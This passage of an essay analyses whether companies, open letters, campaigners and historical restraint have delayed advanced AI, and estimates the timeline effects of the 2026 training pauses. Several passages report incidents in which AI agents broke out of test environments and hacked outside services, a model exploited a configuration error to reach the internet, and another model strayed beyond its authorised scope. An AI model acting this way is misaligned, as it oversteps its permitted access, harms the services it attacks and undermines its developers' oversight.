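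Google already had a chatbot in development. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, later said it would probably have come out "a few months down the line" if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT first, though it still had many problems at the time (reported in NDTV's *We were working on chatbot too*). Pichai had an interest in making Google look close behind, but Anthropic also had an unreleased chatbot, so the public would probably have had something like ChatGPT by the end of 2023.

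The investment that followed might have been harder to replace. If Google had launched first, at a time it chose, its search business would have been less threatened, and the company might not have reorganised around AI so quickly.

Christiano and Oliver Habryka tried to turn the effect into time in the exchange about RLHF. Habryka had guessed that ChatGPT was worth an extra $10 billion of investment. He put all investment in AI in 2023, broadly defined, at $200–500 billion, which makes the extra money 2–5% of the total. If progress rose in proportion to spending, 5% more for one year would save 18 days:

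0.05 × 365 ≈ 18

Christiano, who also considered diminishing returns, thought a rise of 2–5% in a single year would bring AGI forward by less than a week. He estimated that the whole release brought it forward by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. He thought this money would go more directly towards AGI than most AI investment and should count for three to five times as much. He also feared a race between Google and Microsoft.

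Both men made their guesses within a few months of the launch, before companies had committed most of the money they have since spent on data centres. Even Habryka's figure could be too low if ChatGPT was a major cause of that spending, though it could be too high if Google was as close as Pichai claims.

In October 2022, Altman told OpenAI's board that publishing a small model for anyone to run would discourage competitors from releasing similar ones and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded", according to an email quoted by Willison (2026). ChatGPT, a different kind of product, seems to have had the opposite effect on funding.

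### A history without the founders

Some people who fear AI blame Yudkowsky and his allies for starting the race, and assume there would have been more time without them. A thought experiment called the counterfactual quiet AGI timeline disputes this. In this imagined history, Yudkowsky never talks to Hassabis or Altman, and nobody founds DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. Google, Microsoft and a few Chinese companies develop language models as unglamorous office software. Investment lags by years until companies realise how capable larger models can be. By then chips are plentiful, and the companies make up most of the lost time, with hardly anyone working on safety. The author admits that none of this is evidence.

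Given Baidu's results and the growth of models at other companies, someone would probably have tried much larger models eventually, but it could have taken a long time. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, yet nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though infections were killing hundreds of thousands of Americans a year.

It is more doubtful that companies would have made up the lost time. Suppose the boom began with GPT-3 in 2020 and will produce AGI in 2028. If it had started three years later, companies would have had to fit eight years of progress into five to meet the same date, which means progressing 60% faster throughout. If they had progressed only 25% faster, they would have needed 6.4 years, and AGI would arrive about 17 months later than with the 2020 start.

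Chips would have improved somewhat without an AI boom, because people also buy them for phones and games. But manufacturers have built so many AI chips because AI companies ordered them. The quiet timeline avoids this problem by supposing that European antitrust regulators pushed ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, into licensing its technology to other firms. Yudkowsky's absence would not make that more likely. Without that licensing, the late starters would probably make up only part of the lost time. These cases don't support a precise estimate, but a net shift of a year or so seems more plausible than none or a decade.

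### The pause letter of 2023

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

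No leading company announced a pause. Google said in May that it was training a new model, Gemini, and released it in December. Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, in July.

Nobody released a model clearly better than GPT-4 during those six months, but a gap of that length was normal, so it is weak evidence of success. OpenAI had taken nearly three years to get from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and Altman said in April that it was not yet training GPT-5.

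Public positions changed much more. In May, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In the autumn, Britain held an international summit on AI safety, and President Biden ordered developers to report very large training runs. The letter may have contributed to these changes, but so may ChatGPT and GPT-4, which had alarmed many people on their own. None of these measures limited how fast anyone could train a model, and President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

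### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 people who worked at AI developers published the next major letter, "Pacing the Frontier" (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026). By early August, the total had reached 1,324 (Willison, 2026). The signatories warned that the leading companies believe they "could be close to automating AI research". They asked the US government to help build tools that could slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

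Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed the letter, and both companies endorsed it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, called it the most important open letter in years and was encouraged by the level of support. Support varied by company. A copy of the first day's list in akrolsmir (2026), *Pacing the Frontier*, has 533 signatories from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Nearly a quarter of all signatories were anonymous.

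The endorsements are a real change from 2023, when no leading developer backed the call for a pause. But OpenAI and Anthropic could support this letter without delaying their work, while a company that supported the earlier one would have had to stop training its next model.

Three weeks later, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training, and it also used the word "pacing". One possible reason is fear of losing control of the models. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) mentions several others that cynics prefer: the companies might want to shut out competitors, control their spending before selling shares or cope with a shortage of compute. Earlier in July, AI agents had also broken out of tests and attacked real computer systems. Those attacks could have prompted both the letter and the pause. If so, the order of events doesn't show whether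 the letter had any effect.

Almost half of the letter's first signatories came from Anthropic, and the speed-up that METR measured there covers a period that includes the weeks after the letter. An average over a year could hide a brief slowdown, and the signatories had not asked for an immediate one. But there is no sign in the figures that the letter has slowed the company so far.

The signatories could have more effect if they stopped working. Take the earlier example of a field of 10,000 equally productive researchers, three years from AGI, with an exponent of 0.5 on labour. If 1,134 of them left and nobody replaced them, AGI would arrive about ten weeks later:

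3 × (1/√(1 − 0.1134) − 1) ≈ 0.19 years

Many signatories are not researchers, and replacements would reduce the delay. But a strike could stop a company's most important projects, and the formula doesn't include this effect. OpenAI's staff showed their power in November 2023, though they used it to restore Altman as the company's leader rather than to slow its research. After the board dismissed him, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days.

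### Resignations and protests

Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. His reputation made it harder for politicians and journalists to dismiss those dangers, but Google kept developing AI.

Some people who left OpenAI over safety concerns went on to build competing companies. One group founded Anthropic in 2021 and probably matched GPT-3 within about six months. Ilya Sutskever, who had jointly led OpenAI's research team on controlling superintelligence, left in May 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence. The team's other leader, Jan Leike, resigned the same week, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and joined Anthropic.

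One critic guessed in 2023 that Anthropic's existence had already brought AGI forward by three to five months, because competition pushed OpenAI to release new features sooner. The guess relies mostly on the timing of a few products, and OpenAI was also competing with Google. But a founder who leaves one laboratory in protest and starts another has probably not slowed the field down.

Daniel Kokotajlo's departure from OpenAI in 2024 had a clearer result. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose his shares. After journalists reported on these agreements, OpenAI released former employees from them within days, very probably because of public pressure. Former staff could then criticise the company, but there was no visible effect on how fast OpenAI trained its models.

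Street protests have achieved less. In September 2025, activists went on hunger strike outside the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but neither company stopped its work.

People who object to data centres near their homes may have done more to restrict AI's inputs. Data Center Watch, which tracks such opposition, counted $18 billion of American projects blocked and $46 billion delayed amid local resistance between May 2023 and March 2025. Most of the objections concerned electricity, water and noise, not AGI. The effect on when advanced AI arrives is unknown, because a developer who loses one site can often build on another.

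### Why a delay is harder to detect

Founders' effect on the date is easier to study than campaigners'. Founders' companies release models on known dates, so researchers can measure how long rivals took to match them. Court cases have also revealed some of the founders' motives. A successful campaign would stop a model from being trained, which is hard to detect because outsiders rarely know what a company had planned.

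Delays can be detected when the records are good enough. The researcher who timed the responses to GPT-3 estimates that OpenAI could have published its GPT-3 paper four months sooner, and DeepMind its Gopher paper nine months sooner. Both companies seem to have waited partly to understand or reduce the possible harms before others had such models. He thinks these delays significantly slowed the spread of the technology. But the companies made these decisions themselves, and no campaign had publicly demanded them.

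Founders also have an easier task than campaigners. Altman needed only a few willing donors to start OpenAI, and he could do it without Gates or Zuckerberg. If a campaigner persuades two of the three leading laboratories to stop, the third may still continue.

The comparison is partly unfair to campaigners because serious attempts to slow AI began only a few years ago and have had far less money than the companies have spent. Until about 2022, most people who feared a catastrophe from AI dismissed the idea of slowing it down. The campaigners' failure to visibly delay AI is therefore weak evidence that a larger or better-placed effort would also fail. Researchers could more easily test whether the next attempt causes a delay if companies recorded their training plans in advance and explained any changes.

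## Has restraint delayed other technologies, and is AI different?

People have tried to hold back other technologies for centuries, and have often succeeded, for anything from a few months to several decades. AI differs from most of those technologies in ways that make restraint harder.

### The case for inevitability

Many technologists believe that nobody can stop AGI because the rewards are too large, there are too many competitors and knowledge spreads too easily. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) make the strongest version of this argument in *The future of AI is already written*. They compare humanity to a stream that will reach the valley floor whatever barriers people put in its way. They argue that any country that declines to use AI will fall far behind the others, so somebody will eventually build machines that can do every job.

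They cite the long record of simultaneous invention and the convergence of isolated societies on the same technologies. When Hernán Cortés reached the Aztecs in 1519, their civilisation had developed separately from Europe's for over 10,000 years, yet it too had irrigation, currency, the number zero and a tax bureaucracy. Bans have also failed. Britain outlawed the export of industrial machinery in the early 19th century, but smugglers carried the designs abroad. In the 1990s, the United States classed strong encryption as a munition, but its restrictions collapsed within five years as the software spread over the internet.

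The argument depends heavily on the number of competitors. Suppose each developer capable of building AGI has a 90% chance of holding back in a given year and decides independently. The chance that all hold back is 73% with three developers and 35% with ten. But developers may not decide independently. If a law or a shared fear would stop either all of them or none, the chance is 90% however many there are.

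The three men founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate jobs, and their essay ends with a recruitment advertisement. Luke Drago, who co-founded another start-up, Workshop Labs, replied that people can steer technology by developing some kinds before others. Barnett and colleagues concede that delay may be possible, and deny only that people can give up a very useful technology altogether. Someone could therefore accept their whole argument and still expect restraint to delay AGI by years.

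### Did people dismiss slowing AI too soon?

Katja Grace, who also led the AI Impacts surveys of researchers, argued in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that people who feared extinction from AI but ruled out slowing it down were applying a double standard. They had spent 15 years trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence, but thought it delusional to try to persuade people not to build a dangerous one. Grace did not claim to know whether slowing AI was wise, but she thought the first guess should be "probably" and that people should think hard before ruling it out.

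She suspected that her opponents were treating every obstacle to restraint as insurmountable, counting a temporary delay as no delay and a regulation that would miss some projects as worthless. One of her counterexamples comes from medical research, where American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s until the 2000s, while the bacterium killed 500,000 people a year worldwide.

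Matthijs Maas, who studies the law and governance of AI, has since looked for such cases more systematically. His essay *Paths Untaken* (2022), for the legal forum Verfassungsblog, describes promising technologies that people delayed or abandoned even though many had thought them inevitable. He has gathered about 160 candidates, many of which still need proper study. One is Edward Teller's plan for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Another is the mechanised sawmill, which English investors avoided for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned it.

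Maas argues that people underestimate how common restraint is because they remember the weapons that governments built and rarely hear about the ones governments decided against, which are poorly documented, if they were recorded at all. People also tend to assume afterwards that an abandoned technology could never have worked, and that governments would have raced to build it if it could have.

But that assumption is sometimes right, so a list like this can also overcount cases of restraint. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars partly to buyers who thought petrol cars were more masculine, but poor batteries would also have held electric cars back. The list's 160 possible successes can show that restraint happens, but to know how often it succeeds, researchers would also need to count the attempts that failed and agree on what counts as an attempt.

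### Biologists who stopped their own experiments

The best-known scientific moratorium began with one scientist's concern about another's experiments. In the early 1970s, Paul Berg, an American biochemist, was developing a way to join genes from different species, a technique called recombinant DNA. He used a monkey virus that contained tumour genes, and Robert Pollack of the Cold Spring Harbor laboratory feared that the combined DNA might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Berg had not planned to put the DNA into bacteria, but he stopped the work because he could not be sure that his staff were safe.

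Other researchers soon put foreign genes into *E. coli*. On 26 July 1974, Berg and his colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to suspend two kinds of experiment. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* describes the first as giving bacteria resistance to drugs they did not already resist, and the second as linking genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small pieces of DNA that copy themselves inside bacteria. Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had led the work with *E. coli*, also signed the letter. Many scientists protested, but everyone complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

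The full halt lasted seven months. In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and decided that recombinant DNA research could continue under strict rules, which the National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued in July 1976. The NIH could enforce these rules because it paid for most of the research. The danger turned out to be slight, and scientists have since carried out hundreds of millions of such experiments without a documented hazard to public health.

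Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, argued that the Asilomar approach had worked because the scientists doing the research raised the alarm themselves, wanted to write the rules before somebody else did, and settled the matter before opposition became entrenched. He doubted that it would work for newer disputes in which people had money at stake or deep ethical disagreements, such as the one over germline editing, which changes genes that a person's descendants will inherit.

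He may have been too pessimistic about that example. *Trust in Science* finds that scientists handled the gene-editing tool CRISPR much as they had handled recombinant DNA, with informal discussions, a published call for a ban on some uses and then a large conference. Berg signed one of these calls in 2015. Three years later, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls when they were embryos, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison.

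Human cloning has been on hold for even longer. Scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997. Karpf recalls in *The myth of technological inevitability* that for the next five years, *WIRED* magazine told readers to get used to human cloning because it was the future. Almost 30 years after Dolly, nobody is known to have cloned a person. Grace points out that countries with quite different cultures avoided cloning and germline editing without an explicit agreement, even though these technologies might have made them more competitive.

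Barnett and colleagues accept that cloning is a counterexample, but they think it is a weak one. A cloned child takes decades to grow up, so a country that cloned its best scientists would gain nothing for a generation. This is a good reason not to expect the same restraint from AI companies.

### Weapons that governments gave up

The Biological Weapons Convention came into force on 26 March 1975, a month after the Asilomar conference. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) contrasts the conference, which individual scientists organised, with the treaty, which governments made. The United States had already renounced biological weapons in 1969. The treaty restrained the countries that obeyed it, but the Soviet Union, the largest country that didn't, signed it and then secretly expanded its programme, which Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992.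 The treaty had no effective system of inspection, and a laboratory that makes vaccines looks much like one that makes weapons.

Efforts to limit nuclear weapons have gone better. In 1963, President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only nine have them now. Maas estimates that governments began or considered roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes, and most of these ended without a bomb. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them around 1990. Some countries relied on an ally's protection instead, and others gave in to pressure or decided that the weapons were not worth the cost. Nuclear work was also easier to inspect than biological work, because making the fuel for a bomb requires large and unusual plants.

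Barnett and colleagues read the same history differently. The bomb was far more powerful than anything else available, and the countries that most wanted it generally got it. Restraint did not delay the first bomb by much, if at all. In 1939, a few physicists asked their colleagues to stop publishing atomic research so that Germany could not use it. Time's *Doomsday* compares this episode with Berg's letter. The physicists were trying to slow only Germany, and the United States built the bomb within six years.

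But nobody has built AGI yet, which may make it easier to hold back than a weapon that already exists. In AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, Jeffrey Heninger argues that regulation can prevent innovation much more easily than copying. An inventor needs capital, educated staff, the rule of law and the prospect of profit, while someone copying an invention already has a design and knows it works.

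### Nuclear power and geoengineering

Restraint has limited nuclear power much more in some countries than in others. Italians voted against it in a 1987 referendum, and Germany decided in 2011, after the Fukushima accident, to close its nuclear power stations. Germany got 30% of its electricity from them in 2010 and planned to close the last in April 2023, according to AI Impacts' *Nuclear power*. France still gets about 70% of its electricity from nuclear power.

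The United States did not ban nuclear power nationally, but AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* attributes a tenfold increase in the cost of building plants there to safety regulation. Until about 1970, each doubling of nuclear capacity had made new plants cheaper by a roughly constant percentage. When regulators and protesters made plants harder to build, engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply, and high costs then discouraged further building. Regulation may not be solely to blame, as the Carnegie Endowment also points to construction delays, cost overruns and long-lived waste.

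Barnett and colleagues think the restraint on nuclear power is weak evidence about a technology with no substitute, because countries without nuclear power could burn coal or gas instead. Demand for electricity for AI is now weakening that restraint. The AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) criticises governments for loosening nuclear regulation to meet this demand, and cites an American order of May 2025 to reform the nuclear regulator.

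Geoengineering means deliberately changing the planet's environment to counter global warming. The most discussed method is to spray sunlight-reflecting particles into the stratosphere. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates that this would cost $1–10 billion a year and bring global benefits of $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. Yet scientists treated the subject as taboo for decades, and by March 2023 neither of the two outdoor trials proposed since 2010 had gone ahead. Most climate scientists opposed such research, so funders rarely paid for it, and small environmental groups campaigned against each trial.

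The Nobel-winning chemist Paul Crutzen did much to end the taboo in 2006, when he published an article that took geoengineering seriously. Scientists had been publishing one or two papers on the subject each year, but by 2009 they were publishing more than 50. Pollack and Crutzen both had large effects because they spoke up in small fields at an early stage. AI has long since passed that stage, as AI Impacts notes, and many more people have built careers on it.

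Berg's letter also had an advantage over the 2023 and 2026 open letters about AI, because Berg, Boyer and Cohen were leading the research they asked others to suspend, and they suspended it themselves.

### How AI compares

The table gives rough judgements about each technology at the time when people were deciding whether to hold it back.

| Technology | Profit for the developer | Military value | Who could develop it | How visible it was | Agreement about the danger |
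|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Years away | Remote | A small number of laboratories | High, since most shared a funder | Divided, but willing to pause and check |
| Human cloning | Small and slow | Very little | Many laboratories | Low until a birth | Broad ethical objection |
| Biological weapons | None | Uncertain | Many countries | Low | Broad |
| Nuclear weapons | None | Very large | Dozens of countries | Fairly high | Broad |
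| Nuclear power | Moderate and slow | Indirect | Many countries | Very high | Divided |
| Geoengineering | Small for any one company | Little | Large countries | High | Divided |
| Advanced AI | Large and quick | Potentially very large | A few companies, with others close behind | High for data centres, low for algorithms | Divided |

Profit is the clearest difference between AI and the other technologies. Geoengineering might be worth trillions to the world, but a large country that did it alone would gain only around $10 billion a year, and a private company might gain nothing. OpenAI and Anthropic already collect many times $10 billion a year from customers. One reader of *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* points out that a company can train and sell an AI system within a year, and perhaps recover its costs a few years later. Politicians who restrict AI therefore give up benefits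 they can already see.

People have occasionally held back from a technology even when the benefits would have come quickly. In human challenge trials, doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. AI Impacts estimates that such trials might have brought Covid vaccines forward by more than a month and saved billions or trillions of dollars, but nobody ran one until several vaccines had been approved. The committees that judge these trials are blamed if a volunteer dies but get little credit if a vaccine arrives early, and the vaccine makers could not have kept most of the money saved. AI companies, by contrast, can charge for what they produce, and no committee has to approve their training runs.

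Nuclear power also suggests that a ban on selling advanced AI might delay its invention. Even if a company kept using its new system internally, it would lose revenue and experience that could have helped it build the next one. AI Impacts is very uncertain how large this effect would be, and it might be small for a company with patient investors.

Restraint also has to meet a stricter standard for AI, because the first developer to build AGI sets the date, even if everyone else has given up. By contrast, one new power station in France does not undo Germany's decision, and a world with nine nuclear powers is arguably safer than one with thirty. If AI restraint worked as well as nuclear non-proliferation, with most programmes abandoned and nine successful, AGI would still be built, though it might arrive later if the abandoned programmes had been the fastest.

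According to Maas, technologies have also been easier to abandon when they needed years of work before they could earn anything, when a single institution controlled their development, or when the public disliked them. He judged in 2022 that these features were absent or weaker for AI. The public may now be turning against AI, given the opposition to data centres, but AI still makes money at every stage.

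### Why agreement about the danger matters so much

Rivals may race to build AI even when both would be better off stopping. Grace uses a simple game between two countries to show that whether they race depends on how dangerous they think AI is. A country loses 1 point by building AI, and a country that builds alone takes 10 points from its rival. If AI is safe, the game is an arms race, because each country does better by building AI whether or not its rival does.

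Now suppose that if anyone builds, there is a 50% chance of a disaster in which each country loses 10 points. The table shows one country's average result.

| | Rival builds | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Country builds** | −6 | −1 |
| **Country holds back** | −10 | 0 |

Each country now does best by copying the other, so neither has a reason to start building while the other holds back, or to stop while the other keeps building.

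With these payoffs, a country whose rival holds back should also hold back only if it puts the chance of disaster above 45%:

9 − 20 × *p* < 0

where *p* is the chance of disaster and the left-hand side is the average gain from building alone. A country that thinks the chance is 10% will build even if its rival has stopped. But a disaster that might kill everyone should probably count for far more than the prize. If it costs 100 points instead of 10, the threshold falls to about 8%.

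Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, developed this argument in a 2026 essay on what he calls capability restraint. He compares the situation to a stag hunt, a game in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all cooperate. This is more hopeful than an arms race, but it makes pessimism dangerous, because a country that assumes its rival will cheat has a reason to cheat first. The comparison also implies that two governments that agree about the danger may be able to stop without much enforcement. But a government that doesn't believe in the danger will continue anyway, and may not want an agreement.

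Biologists in 1974 disagreed about the danger too, but they gave up little by pausing for seven months, so even the doubters went along. AI companies would have to give up much more. Accidents might make agreement more likely, since opponents of nuclear power still cite Fukushima years later, but a serious AI accident could also come too late.

### How long could restraint on AI last?

Carlsmith thinks governments could perhaps hold back the most dangerous AI for a few years, but probably not for decades. He argues that if people who reject restraint accept that humanity survives some realistic futures only by slowing down, they are in effect planning to die in those futures. He also warns against judging what is possible by today's politics, because voters and governments may behave very differently once AI has visibly changed their lives. Governments have acted on a huge scale before, as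 when the Allies mobilised 60 to 80 million people in the Second World War.

But he also takes the harms of delay seriously. About 0.75% of people die each year, and he puts the yearly risk of a civilisation-ending catastrophe unrelated to AI at around 0.1%. If a safe superintelligence would end both risks, a year of delay is worthwhile only if it reduces the danger from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks the first few years of delay could easily do that. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, considering only people alive today, has argued for a delay of a few years at most.

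Restraint could also do harm that these figures leave out. A body strong enough to stop AI everywhere might abuse its power, and democracies that slowed down might lose their lead to authoritarian governments. Carlsmith is especially worried about the abuse of power. He is fairly hopeful about laws within one country, where a neutral regulator could examine each company's secrets. Rival countries would find it much harder to trust a shared inspector, who might pass one side's secrets to the other.

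Computing power gives governments their best means of control. A handful of companies, including ASML and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, supply the equipment and chips for advanced AI, and large data centres are hard to hide. In this respect AI resembles nuclear weapons. Algorithms are more like biological weapons because a small team can improve them in secret, and Carlsmith cites the Soviet biological weapons programme as a warning. He adds that enough surveillance to rule out secret research everywhere would itself be frightening.

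He uses a 2024 estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If the leading developer stops, a secret project with the same algorithms and a tenth of the compute can catch up once algorithms are ten times as efficient:

log₂(10) × 8 ≈ 27 months

With a hundredth of the compute, it would need about four and a half years. The estimated halving time ranges from five to 14 months, so the first figure could be anywhere from about one and a half to four years.

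AI-driven research could shorten these times. If algorithms now improve three times as fast, the top of Cotra's range for Anthropic, 27 months becomes nine. But a secret project would have less compute for experiments. In Cotra's simple model, a project with as much research labour as the leader but a tenth of the compute progresses about a third as fast, so the time returns to a little over two years. If AI does most of the research, the project would also have less labour, because AI researchers run on compute. With a tenth of the leader's labour and compute, it would need about seven years.

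## Can one company delay arrival by pausing?

A company that pauses while its rivals carry on can delay the first AGI by no more than its lead over them. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped parts of their work for between 11 days and several months. Since the leading companies are rarely more than a few months apart, the pauses in training have probably delayed AGI by a few weeks at most, and perhaps not at all.

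### The pauses of 2026

In the year's longest delay, Anthropic held back the release of Claude Mythos from February to June. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in October that the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches essay that is otherwise scathing about the company, quotes the remark.

OpenAI's pauses followed security failures. In July, its agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI immediately stopped using its frontier models for research tasks that could run code or reach the internet, then resumed these tasks one by one. On 18 August, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026)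 that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and developers reward good results. Its largest planned run was still on hold, while smaller training runs and evaluations continued. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*.

Anthropic took similar steps that summer. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, reports that the company halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments (the simulated settings in which models practise) for several weeks.

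On 12 September, Amodei published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". Within nine hours, Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis had endorsed it, as Berkowitz (2026) recounts in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Anthropic committed to giving independent evaluators access like an employee's, and OpenAI promised to do the same, but neither company promised to stop training any model.

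Eight days later, one of OpenAI's research models exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI suspended training of its most capable models, along with evaluations and internal work in which they used tools. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments, and they found previously unknown flaws. Training resumed on 1 October, "11 days" after the pause began, according to a company statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company barred internet access when training restarted.

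OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Like a ban on sales, shelving a release delays a model's use but not its creation.

Anthropic announced its longest training delay on 30 November, in Amodei's second essay on pacing. It had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage, in which a model learns from an enormous dataset. Amodei wanted time to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft, and to make the model behave more as its developers intend. He said no security incident had prompted the decision (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays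 model training, urges AI guardrails*). If he is not satisfied with progress by January, Anthropic will wait longer.

Smaller research projects continued. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mainly from the reinforcement learning, pretraining and model operations teams, and is moving more than 100 others. It has also paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. It is trying out a 14-day wait before using any new model that advances the frontier for research on making later models more capable.

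### The pause and the lead

If the leading company pauses and nobody else changes course, the first arrival of AGI moves by the shorter of the pause and the lead:

delay = min(*pause*, *lead*)

Suppose the leader pauses for six weeks. If it was 12 weeks ahead of its closest rival, it still builds advanced AI first, six weeks later than it would have, and loses half its lead. If it was only three weeks ahead, the rival gets there first, and advanced AI arrives three weeks later than it would have without the pause. A pause by a company that was already behind doesn't delay arrival.

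A company's lead also limits the total delay it can cause by pausing repeatedly. If a company with a 12-week lead pauses three times for six weeks each, it delays AGI by 12 weeks, not 18.

However, rivals might respond by pausing too, or by slowing down because they feel less pressure. They might instead speed up if customers and investors abandon the company that paused. The table assumes that the leader was a year from AGI when it began its six-week pause.

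| What every rival does | First arrival if the lead was 12 weeks | First arrival if the lead was 3 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Carries on as before | 6 weeks later | 3 weeks later |
| Also pauses for six weeks | 6 weeks later | 6 weeks later |
| Works 10% more slowly from then on | 6 weeks later | 6 weeks later |
| Works 10% faster from then on | 6 weeks later | 2 weeks earlier |

In the worst case, the pause cuts the time a rival needs from 55 weeks to 50, so AGI arrives sooner. Even with a 12-week lead, the leader would beat such a rival by only about a day.

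Even without an agreement, two companies' pauses can delay advanced AI longer than either pause would alone. Suppose Anthropic is three weeks ahead of OpenAI and ten weeks ahead of Google, and pauses delay Anthropic by six weeks and OpenAI by four. Anthropic still develops advanced AI first, six weeks late. If OpenAI had not paused, it would have been first, and the delay would have been three weeks. But if Google were only two weeks behind Anthropic and did not pause, the delay would be two weeks despite both pauses.

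Amodei hopes that rivals will imitate Anthropic. He asks people who take a job there because of some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in it. OpenAI's promise to admit evaluators fits his account. The evidence that companies copy each other's pauses is much weaker. OpenAI's pauses followed its own incidents. Its essay about limits on superintelligence, published a few hours after Amodei's on 30 November, described its September pause but announced no new one. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's proposals. Those releases don't show how fast Google was training its next model, but they give no sign of a pause.

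Zvi Mowshowitz raises a different objection in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He thinks that by setting its example while racing towards superintelligence, Anthropic encourages others to do both. He adds that a company can set a good example from second place.

### How much time does a pause cost?

A six-week delay to one stage of development may set a company back by much less than six weeks. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's smaller research projects will make up some, but by no means all, of the lost time.

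New chips also arrive during a pause. If a company's computing power doubles every six months, it has about 17% more after a six-week pause. A training run that would have taken 12 weeks then takes just over ten, so the company recovers nearly two of the six weeks it lost. Researchers use the term "overhang" for compute or ideas that build up unused during a pause.

Other safety measures could slow a company down more than its pauses do. Suppose that Anthropic had 1,000 equally productive researchers working on capabilities and moved 150 of them to safety without replacing them. With the exponent of 0.5 on labour used for the single engineer, a year's progress would take about a month longer:

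(1/√0.85 − 1) × 52 ≈ 4.4 weeks

OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of the computing it covers. If OpenAI monitored all its research computing this way, monitoring would take up a sixth of the total. In Cotra's simple model, a year's progress would then take about five weeks longer. The actual delay is smaller because OpenAI doesn't monitor everything this way. The monitoring may also save time by preventing another incident like the one in July, which led to weeks of disruption.

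Anthropic's 14-day wait costs very little for now. If the withheld model would make research 10% faster than the model already in use, the company loses

14 × 10% = 1.4 days

of progress each time. Four such models a year would cost less than six days altogether. The loss would be smaller still if Anthropic would have spent part of those two weeks testing the model anyway.

The same wait delays progress more as AI contributes more to research. If a new model would double the pace of research, a company that waits 14 days to use it loses 14 days of progress at the old pace, which takes a week to make up at the new one. If AI systems could one day build their own successors in a week, a 14-day wait would stretch each generation from seven days to 21 and cut the pace by two-thirds. Amodei therefore compares a waiting period to the control rods that keep a nuclear reaction from running away.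 He wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days.

Work on safety, security and alignment is exempt from the 14-day wait, and Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides for itself which work qualifies. Exempt work is hard to distinguish from other work, as the dispute over RLHF showed.

### How far ahead are the leaders?

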